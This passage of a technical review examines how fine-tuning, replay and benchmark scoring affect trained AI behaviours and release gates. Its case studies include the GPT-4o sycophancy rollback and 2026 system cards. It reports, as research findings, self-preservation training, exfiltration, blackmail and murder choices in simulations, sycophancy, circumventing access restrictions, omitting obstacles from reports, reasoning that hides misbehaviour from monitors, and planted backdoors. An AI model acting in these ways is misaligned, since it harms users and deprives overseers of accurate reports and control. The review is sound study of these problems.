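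The evidence for the other replay model is weaker. That model came from an earlier series of experiments and does not continue from the same checkpoint, so de la Fuente and Conmy caution against reading much into the exact size of the contrast. They also give two murder rates for it, 0.48 in one appendix and 0.353 in another, without explaining the difference. The table uses the lower figure; the higher one would raise the harmful-choice rate from 0.41 to 0.47. Both harmful-choice rates are close to the original model's, so the trained behavior was lost in either case.

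### Why replay afterwards erases the behavior

Replaying a model's own answers pulls it toward the checkpoint that wrote them, just as InstructGPT's replay pulled the model toward its pretraining text. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replays answers from the most recent checkpoint, which already has the skills they want to keep. De la Fuente and Conmy replayed answers from the original Qwen3-32B, which had not been trained on the impermanence examples, so their replay pulls the model back toward its state before the behavioral training.

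A simplified example shows why the same pull can be harmless in one run and destructive in another. Let $x$ measure how far the behavioral data has changed some property of the model, from 0 for the original to 1 for a complete change. The behavioral data pulls $x$ toward 1, and replay pulls it toward 0 with relative strength $r$. While the model trains on both,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (1-x) - r\,x,$$

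where $t$ is the amount of training, so $x$ settles at $1/(1+r)$. If the developer adds replay only after $x$ has reached 1, the first term is missing and $x$ shrinks as $e^{-rt}$.

Suppose the replayed answers contain a lot of the model's own reasoning style ($r = 10$) but very little of its outlook ($r = 0.1$). The table shows how much of each change remains.

| Training | Impermanence outlook | Claude's reasoning style |
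|---|---|---|
| Replay mixed in from the start | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Replay afterwards, short ($t = 0.3$) | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Replay afterwards, long ($t = 30$) | 0.05 | 0.00 |

During mixed training, the impermanence examples easily outweigh replay's weak pull on the outlook. Nothing opposes that pull if replay runs alone afterwards, so even a weak pull eventually undoes the change. The strengths in this example are invented, but they suggest that a short period of replay after training could restore the reasoning style before the outlook fades.

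Xu, Prasanna and Westover (2026) found something similar with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. In *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, they planted fifteen backdoors in copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, then tried to remove them by training on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. This made the models worse at mathematics. The best remedy they tried was to train briefly afterwards on answers the backdoored model itself had written. That extra training often restored the mathematics scores with little return of the backdoor, and the tradeoff was best after 320 examples.

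That seems to contradict de la Fuente and Conmy, who found that replay afterwards erased the trained behavior. The difference may come from the amount of replay or from the behavior itself. The general prompts in the replay set did not contain the backdoor's trigger, so training on the replayed answers was unlikely to bring the backdoor back. An outlook on impermanence can affect answers to many ordinary prompts, so replaying such prompts could erase it. Xu, Prasanna and Westover also picked checkpoints by how often the backdoor appeared, which a developer who didn't know the trigger could not do.

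They also tested a form of mixing, which did worse than training on the Llama answers alone. Half of the examples paired the backdoored model's own answers with prompts that began with a special tag, so the model could learn to keep its old behavior only when the tag was present. Plain mixing, as in the Qwen3-32B experiment, provides no such cue.

Their warning about on-model data applies to both experiments. A model's own answers might carry an unwanted trait back into it even when nothing in the text looks suspicious, so filtering the replay set for visible signs of the trait might not be enough. This problem could get worse as models become more capable.

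A developer could avoid the pull toward the original model by having the newly trained model write the replay answers. But replay has to repair that model's damaged reasoning, so the developer would need to discard its bad answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues do this by keeping only the highest-scoring answers. When they replayed the lowest-scoring ones instead, the model forgot more than it did with ordinary replay of recorded answers.

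*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) supports mixing in replay data to preserve capabilities, though the scores reported here don't measure trained behaviors. In its experiment, a model learned grade-school mathematics by matching a teacher model's predictions. One version of the training also included coding prompts on which the original model acted as the teacher. Compared with training without this replay, five of eight scores on other benchmarks improved, and the GSM8K score fell by only 0.18 points. The score on the 2025 AIME problems rose by 6.67 points, even though the replayed prompts were about code.

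### Replay answers from another model

Who writes the replayed answers also matters. As a control, de la Fuente and Conmy had a Claude Sonnet model answer the same 2,956 prompts and mixed its answers into the training. With this off-model replay, the model scored 38.9% on GPQA, compared with 71.7% when Qwen3-32B wrote the answers and 48% with no replay. General prompts alone are therefore not enough to protect GPQA performance, though the control was a single run with one outside model, and other models' answers might do better. The harmful-choice rate stayed near zero with both Sonnet's answers (1.0%) and Qwen's (1.5%).

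In smaller experiments, De la Fuente and Conmy separated the effect of an answer's content from the effect of which model wrote it. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animals in one set of runs and to argue for its own continued operation in another. GPT-4.1 drafted every training answer, and then GPT-4.1, Sonnet 5 or Qwen3.5-4B itself rewrote the draft to make the reasons more explicit. The original model scored about 0.73 on GPQA. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 0.67 in the animal experiment and 0.69 in the self-preservation experiment. After training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Sonnet 5, it scored between 0.57 and 0.60.

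Training on rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the same family, preserved GPQA scores about as well as training on the small model's own rewrites. The damage therefore seems to depend more on how closely the text resembles what the model in training would write than on the capability of the model that wrote it.

However, on-model rewrites produced weaker versions of both traits. The same tradeoff appeared when Qwen3-32B wrote its own impermanence examples. Its GPQA score was then 0.61 and its harmful-choice rate was 0.12, which corresponds to a retained share of about 0.75. Mixed replay, which leaves the Claude-written examples unchanged and uses the model's own answers only for unrelated prompts, did better on both measures in all three runs.

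Another protection excluded from the training loss the 5% of Claude's tokens to which the original Qwen model assigned the lowest probability. This gave a GPQA score of 0.63 and a harmful-choice rate of 0.04. Combining it with mixed replay was worse than replay alone, with a GPQA score of 0.66 and a harmful-choice rate that rose to 0.14. Two protections that each preserve the behavior can therefore weaken it when a developer combines them.

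Prasanna, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, attribute the damage to a change in reasoning style. A reasoning model learns to solve problems with its own habits of phrasing, layout and checking, and off-model data pushes it into habits it uses poorly. They trained several models on other models' answers to general chat prompts. The trained models often got worse at long mathematics problems, even when the answers came from much stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so imitation of a weaker teacher cannot be the whole cause.

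Several of their other results fit this explanation. Starting the model's answer with text from an earlier version of the model quickly improved its performance. Training it on lists of numbers from another model, which contain no reasoning to imitate, did much less harm. Training on a small amount of on-model data about unrelated topics usually restored most of the lost performance, as it did for Qwen3-32B. Llama 70B recovered less fully when the researchers had trained all of its parameters.

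Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared replaying the original reference answers with replaying answers the model wrote itself. They trained three models on eight tasks in sequence and measured how much accuracy on each earlier task had changed by the end. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost an average of 13.93 points without replay, 4.27 points with the reference answers and 2.29 points with its own answers. The replay set was always 1% of the size of the new training data. The other two models showed similar reductions.

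Other results are less favorable to mixing. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming answers from a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, and its GPQA score fell from 60.2 to 55.8. When they used an equal mix of GPT-OSS's answers and Qwen's own, the score was still only 57.4, about a third of the way back to the original, although the share of on-model data was more than twice that in the Qwen3-32B experiment. On the 2025 AIME problems, the model trained on the mix scored 61.6, below both the original (69.2) and the model trained only on GPT-OSS answers (66.5). Huang and colleagues trained for up to nine passes over the data, compared with one for Qwen3-32B, which may have given the model more time to learn the off-model style.

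In the paper's own method, the student writes the connecting phrases and the larger model writes the parts that solve the problem. With this method, the GPQA score stayed at 59.3, and the score on a set of programming problems rose from 55.1 to 62.9. This supports the idea that style causes much of the damage.

On-model data does not fully prevent forgetting either. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting when they taught a model new tasks using only answers it had written before training began. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass reduced the forgetting. These answers were the new training data, not replay, but the result suggests that a model's own answers become less useful as it changes, and De la Fuente and Conmy generated their replay set only once.

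### Unfinished answers and the choice of benchmark

Much of the GPQA loss came from questions the model never answered. After behavioral training that updated all its parameters, Qwen3-32B gave a final answer to only about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% for the original model. On the rest, it kept reasoning until it reached the 20,000-token limit. A higher limit would probably not help, because the trained models reached nearly all of their correct answers well before it. Mixed replay raised the share answered to 96%.

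The training reduced the model's accuracy as well as making it fail to finish some questions. Of the questions it answered, it got about 71% right (0.505 divided by 0.71), which matches the original model's overall accuracy. But those questions were easier than the ones it failed to finish, and the original model got more than 71% of them right.

The scoring rules can hide or exaggerate such a failure. De la Fuente and Conmy found that a lenient answer extractor sometimes gave the model credit when it had not committed to an answer. They also found that a lower token limit cut off the original model during normal reasoning. They therefore counted only clear final answers and used the higher limit. Anyone running a release gate needs to set these rules before training and record missing answers separately from wrong ones.

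Some benchmarks would not detect the problem. De la Fuente and Conmy retested the animal-welfare models on 400 MMLU questions and found no clear difference between training on GPT-4.1's rewrites and training on the model's own. On 400 mathematics problems, both kinds of training lowered scores by similar amounts. Only GPQA showed a clear difference between them. Prasanna and colleagues likewise found that off-model training did little harm to MMLU and IFEval scores. They point out that an MMLU answer is a single token, so a model can do well on it without long reasoning. A regression suite built mainly from MMLU and IFEval could pass a model that no longer finishes hard problems.

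Mixed replay may have restored reasoning on general questions but left it impaired on prompts that resemble the impermanence examples. GPQA would not detect this, and De la Fuente and Conmy did not test for it. Damage of this kind can depend on the prompt. In one of Prasanna and colleagues' experiments, a model was trained on its own answers under one label and another model's answers under a second label. It then reasoned normally under the first label and poorly under the second. A developer could check for such damage with reasoning problems set inside conversations about loss or change.

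### How later training wears the behavior away

Developers often fine-tune a model again after alignment training, for reasons unrelated to behavior. De la Fuente and Conmy tested how such training affects the impermanence behavior in two models released by Li and colleagues. One had only been fine-tuned on Claude's answers, while the other had gone through midtraining first. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both on general instructions with answers from Qwen3-32B.

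GPQA scores recovered in both models while harmful choices became more common. At its worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of its behavioral improvement, compared with 39% for the midtrained model. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sizes are uncertain. But the first result matches what happened when replay was added afterwards, and this time the starting checkpoint is known, so that earlier finding is more believable.

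Midtraining also had advantages before any later training. In a separate test, the midtrained model scored 56.6% on GPQA, compared with 46.0% for the other model, and its average harmful-choice rate was 4.3% instead of 12.3%. Within that average, exfiltration fell from 20.0% to zero, but murder rose from 4.7% to 8.7%.

Details of the later training affected how much of the behavior survived. Continuing to train the same LoRA parameters weakened it faster than adding a new set or training the whole model. The general prompts mixed into the original behavioral training also affected how much survived. De la Fuente and Conmy regard these comparisons as suggestive, since most rest on one run.

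Ordinary safety training is known to be fragile in the same way. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. Safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or only a small part of the network. Another explanation, called elasticity, is that a model tends to revert toward what it learned in pretraining, because it saw much more data there. Elasticity would also explain why behavior learned in midtraining lasts longer, if the model also reverts toward what it learned from documents at that stage.

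Other research on training with documents partly supports this. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that had learned better behavior during pretraining kept it through fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code, with no sign of elasticity. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained Claude models on documents about Anthropic's constitution for them and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, which reduced blackmail in a simulated scenario from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged, so training aimed only at capabilities would be a harder test.

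OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes such a test, in which the effect mostly disappeared. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, and another copy on documents in which they behave badly. Both copies then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The first copy still gave better answers on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. In more realistic chat tests, the two copies were mostly similar. In agentic tests, their average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model without midtraining.

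The OpenAI documents were fictional scenarios, not explanations of a spec, so the effects of the two kinds of midtraining may differ in how long they last. De la Fuente and Conmy used only supervised fine-tuning, and they name capability-focused reinforcement learning as the next thing to test. No one yet knows whether the impermanence behavior would survive that training, with or without mixed replay.

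## Benchmarks that reward guessing

Many benchmarks give points for confident guessing, so a model that learns to admit ignorance can fail a capability check without having forgotten anything.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring helps explain why models still produce hallucinations, or plausible but false statements. They imagine two similar models, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The second scores higher, so developers who choose between versions by accuracy will tend to pick models that guess.

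Kalai and colleagues give a proof about incentives. They did not train models under different scoring rules to measure how much hallucination such selection causes. That gap hardly matters for a release gate, because a gate that counts only correct answers records a loss of ability when the model stops guessing, whatever made it guess in the first place.

### A gate that rejects the more honest model

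Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 test questions and guesses on the other 400, with a 25% chance of being right each time. Its expected score is 70%. Alignment fine-tuning then teaches it to answer "I don't know" to those 400 questions. It still knows the same 600 answers but now scores 60%, so a gate with a two-point tolerance rejects it.

The last row of the table adds a model that really has lost knowledge. It knows only 467 answers and guesses on the rest.

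| Model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 700 | 300 | 0 | 70% |
| After learning to admit ignorance | 600 | 0 | 400 | 60% |
| After losing knowledge | 600 | 400 | 0 | 60% |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the last two models, although one gives no wrong answers and the other gives 400. A larger test or better statistics wouldn't help, because the ten-point drop is real.

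The retrained model needs 680 correct answers to pass the gate, so it has to keep guessing on about 320 of the 400 questions. Its wrong answers then fall from 300 to 240 instead of to zero, so the retained share is 0.2.

Adding an honesty benchmark to the suite would not solve this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, argues that a few extra tests are not enough while the main ones reward guessing. The argument is even stronger when a gate sets a separate limit on each benchmark, because a high honesty score then cannot make up for lower accuracy.

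### Penalizing wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose setting a confidence target $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores zero. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table applies this rule to the gate example, with scores in points per 100 questions.

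| Confidence target $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Before training | After learning to admit ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

The two versions tie at 0.25 because that is how often the guesses are right. With any higher target, the retrained model scores better and passes the gate. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

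School examinations have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty in the prompt and applying it to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench instead of creating new ones. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty, a model that guesses often does best when the penalty is low, and one that often abstains does best when it is high. If the prompt does state it, a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

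*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, mostly uses an equivalent rule that gives $t$ points for abstaining and zero for a wrong answer. Both rules rank models identically, but score differences under the second are $1-t$ times those under the first. At a target of 0.75, an eight-point drop under the penalty rule is a two-point drop under the other, so a developer who switches rules also has to change the tolerance.

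A gate that states the penalty tests both what the model knows and whether it responds to the penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found some of this ability in Gemma 27B. Without instructions about confidence, the model tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%, and it abstained more when the instructions set a higher threshold. Training a model to do this can fail. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) introduces a training method and notes that an earlier method did not produce distinct behavior for different targets.

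Changing the gate also does not change the training reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning on GSM8K typically gives zero reward to any response without the right number, so training does not encourage the model to decline. It links this to a finding that models trained this way also fail to decline on other tasks where they should. A developer who uses a benchmark as a gate and as a source of rewards would need to change the scoring in both places.

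### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA's graders mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI used it to compare gpt-5-thinking-mini, which often abstains, with the older o4-mini, which rarely does. Kalai and colleagues later ran a similar comparison, first with the questions alone and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

| Comparison | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
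|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| 2026, plain questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| 2026, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| 2026, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| 2026, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In OpenAI's figures, the newer model is two points less accurate but gives about a third as many wrong answers. It would barely pass a gate with a two-point tolerance and would fail in the 2026 comparison, where the gap is 4.6 points.

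The last two rows show that the gap doesn't come from missing knowledge. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini. The instruction to guess made GPT-5-mini answer another 62% of the questions, but only about 9% of those extra answers were right, so its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate by 56 percentage points.

These are two separate models, so the comparison doesn't show what honesty training does to a single one. It does show that the incentive to guess is not decisive, because OpenAI released the newer model despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA. OpenAI evidently did not treat that score as a strict limit.

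A second experiment in the 2026 paper comes closer to a before-and-after test. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table gives percentages without and then with this check. The error rates are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
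| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 |

The check does not change a model's parameters, so no knowledge was lost. Yet for all four models, the check would fail a two-point limit on accuracy but score better under a penalty of 1.

When the prompts stated the scoring rule, the check improved the average score of every model at every penalty, including zero. But at zero penalty, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that result doesn't show that models can abstain without losing points. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question. They therefore remained overconfident even though the prompt stated the penalty for a mistake.

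### Telling caution from lost knowledge

Some drops in accuracy are real losses. The consistency check discarded right answers along with wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 correct answers per 100 questions while avoiding 19 errors. A model can also become so cautious that it declines questions it could easily answer. That may be why Qwen 2.5's SimpleQA score fell after unprotected safety training, but it's impossible to tell from the score alone whether the model forgot the answers or stopped giving them.

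One remedy is to count unnecessary abstentions directly. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) does this with False Abstention Cost, which counts abstentions only on questions the model has already shown it can answer. For a release gate, the developer would take the questions the old model got right and count how many the new one declines.

Lucky guesses complicate this. In the gate example, 100 of the old model's 700 correct answers were lucky guesses, and the new model is right to decline those questions. The developer could ask the old model each question four times and keep only the questions it gets right every time. If guesses are independent, this would keep only about 2 of the 400 guessed questions. But models often repeat the same guess, so some lucky guesses would remain.

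A simpler check is to tell the model to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. If accuracy recovers, the model was being cautious. If it doesn't, the model may have lost knowledge or ignored the instruction. Counting its abstentions would show whether it ignored the instruction.

Multiple-choice tests can serve as another check, depending on how the developer scores them. Some evaluation software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and counts the most probable one as its choice, without asking for a written answer. The model cannot abstain, so learning to say "I don't know" need not affect the score. Such a test would neither reject the honest model in the gate example nor detect its improvement. If accuracy falls on written answers and stays the same on this kind of test, the model has probably become more cautious.

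The developer should also separate abstentions from unfinished answers like those of Qwen3-32B, which score zero too but are genuine failures.

Calibration error, which weight averaging reduced in some models, cannot replace these counts. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error.

### How widely benchmarks count abstention

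In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval and SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades chat responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing false claims. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and abstention matters less for some, such as IFEval, which mostly doesn't test factual knowledge.

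Several newer benchmarks count abstention separately. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave descriptions that matched the subject they were asked about 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. *KGHaluBench* also warns against too much caution, since GPT-5-Mini declined about half of the questions.

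*PhantomBench* (2026) asks about concepts that don't exist and counts every response except an abstention as a hallucination. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score, so a developer would also need to test it on answerable questions. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that search documents before answering, reports ordinary accuracy alongside a score with a penalty of 4. The prompts don't mention the penalty, because the test is meant to measure how the products normally behave. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the penalty unstated has this advantage, since users rarely specify a confidence threshold.

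Release reports differ in whether they penalize wrong answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, whereas Google's announcement of Gemini 3 used accuracy as its headline result on SimpleQA. It is unclear how many developers' internal gates give credit for abstaining.

Among public rankings, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gives some weight to abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's benchmark of factual questions, which penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. In version 4 of the index, accuracy on this benchmark and the hallucination rate each counted for 6.25%, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. The current weights are 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination,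 according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Even with the new weights, the honest model in the gate example would earn 11 of the 15 available points and the guessing model 7. But the change made guessing more attractive. For one more answer to raise the index, the honest model needed at least a 71% chance of being right under the old weights, but needs only 56% under the new ones.

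A developer using the hallucination rate in a gate should check its definition. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the share of wrong answers among responses that are not correct. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score (accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers), 67, with 79% accuracy. It answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, but its hallucination rate is about 57%, because those errors make up more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

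This rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its rate is 50%, because 20 of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly were wrong answers. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 67% (20 of 30) even though it makes no new mistakes. A gate that limited increases in this rate would reject the better model, whereas a limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions would not.

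## The GPT-4o sycophancy update: a model that passed its evaluations

A release process can also approve a model whose behavior has worsened. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT after the new version had done well in most of its checks. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published an explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, followed by a more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

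OpenAI began rolling out the update to ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It had expected a subtle change and did not announce it in advance. But besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

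### How the reward changed

When OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with reinforcement learning, the reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes involving memory and more recent data.

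In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it reported that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it published no training runs that separate the effects of the changes.

The earlier example of a model that flatters users in 20% of its answers shows how harmless-looking changes can combine badly. Suppose the main reward signal lowers the reward by 1 when the model flatters, and each of two changes to the training raises it by 0.6. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$, the best possible model under each reward flatters at these rates:

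| Training | Net effect of flattery on the reward | Rate of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | −1.0 | 3% |
| Either change alone | −0.4 | 10% |
| Both changes | +0.2 | 27% |

With these invented numbers, training still reduces flattery from its starting rate of 20% if the developer makes either change alone, but increases it if the developer makes both. The developer therefore has to test the combined model for flattery.

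### The checks before launch

OpenAI did evaluate the combined model. The table lists the checks in its launch process at the time.

| Check | What it covered | Result or role |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt that its behavior was slightly off |
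| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Could block a launch |
| Frontier risk tests | Severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | For potentially frontier models |
| Red teaming | Deliberate attempts to find harmful behavior | For frontier models and risky new products |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

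OpenAI doesn't say whether the frontier risk tests and red teaming applied to this update. None of the launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI did test for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress rather than to decide whether a model could launch.

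The expert testers came closest to noticing the problem. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favorable numbers, and it launched the model because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this decision wrong.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new reward. A model trained to earn approval tends to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for the user. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

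### A missing test rather than shielding

GPT-4o's behavioral training made the model more sycophantic, and no test in the suite was designed to detect the change. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a capability protection undid this training, as later replay undid Qwen3-32B's. OpenAI published no sycophancy scores for the training, so the retained share cannot be calculated.

Good results on the suite's other tests still strengthened the case for release. The main results for Rufus-Air's open recipe had a similar gap, with no measure of harmful compliance. The consequences became visible with GPT-4o because hundreds of millions of people used the product.

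If users rated flattering answers higher, the A/B test would have favored the sycophantic model, much as accuracy scores favor guessing. A sycophancy test would then have conflicted with the A/B test, and OpenAI would have needed a rule for which result to follow.

### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised such a rule. It said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It didn't specify how much of this evidence would be enough. It also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

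Sycophancy scores improved greatly in later models. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a collection of benchmark results, lists a prevalence score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for gpt-5-main and 4 for gpt-5-thinking. If these scores are percentages of answers, a useful test need not be large. With about 700 graded conversations per model, a one-sided test at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14.5% to 19.5%.

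OpenAI also began to publish results on emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests.) OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update released the same month, and reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

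OpenAI also changed how it communicates about updates. It later admitted that its release notes for the April 2025 update contained too little information. When it updated ChatGPT's everyday models in August 2026, it published a separate system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026).

A sycophancy test that measures only flattery can create a new problem. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, presumably meaning needlessly discouraging ones. A gate should therefore also include cases where the user is right or the work is good.

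### Behavioral results in 2026 system cards

Recent system cards report far more about behavior than OpenAI's 2025 launch process measured. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, up from 60.5 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Misaligned outcomes in simulated office work, such as unauthorized purchases, fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. Both results improved, so OpenAI did not have to sacrifice one for the other.

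Sycophancy is less prominent. It appears in none of the headings in the card's safety and alignment sections, although one benchmark covers emotional reliance in long simulated conversations.

The Astra card does describe alignment evaluations that can block a model. OpenAI introduced them after its models attacked systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. A model has to go through these evaluations before employees can use it widely as a coding agent, but OpenAI's description doesn't specify a score the model must reach.

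By contrast, OpenAI publishes numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, for example, the threshold for "High" capability is 31%, and GPT-6 Sol scored 50.6%. These thresholds help OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needs, but they don't set a minimum standard for its behavior or limit how far its useful abilities may fall.

The closest thing to a tradeoff rule in the card is about monitoring. Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. OpenAI released Astra anyway, citing its better results on alignment tests. It says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit, which it doesn't specify, unless it finds new ways to show that good behavior carries over to new situations. Under this rule, OpenAI would weigh one kind of safety evidence against another, without considering capability.

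Developers often compare a new model with the previous one instead of setting a threshold. A rule that only forbids regressions lets a long-standing fault continue from one release to the next. In one test, Astra tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a developer that required a rate below 10% would have rejected both models.

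Even regressions don't necessarily stop a release. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarizes one such case from November, and the developers' cards describe others.

| Model | Reported problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, OpenAI | Went beyond the user's intent more readily than GPT-5.5 in coding tasks | Disclosed the problem and released the model |
| Claude Fable 5, Anthropic | Some worse responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm | Changed the system prompt and planned to improve the training of later models |
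| GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz | Omitted known obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra, and resisted jailbreaks less well | Adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses |

These decisions may have been reasonable. A system prompt can correct a narrow fault without another round of training, and a problem in coding tasks may matter less than an improvement elsewhere. But unless a developer states in advance how much regression it will accept, outsiders cannot tell whether it applied a standard or chose one after seeing the results.

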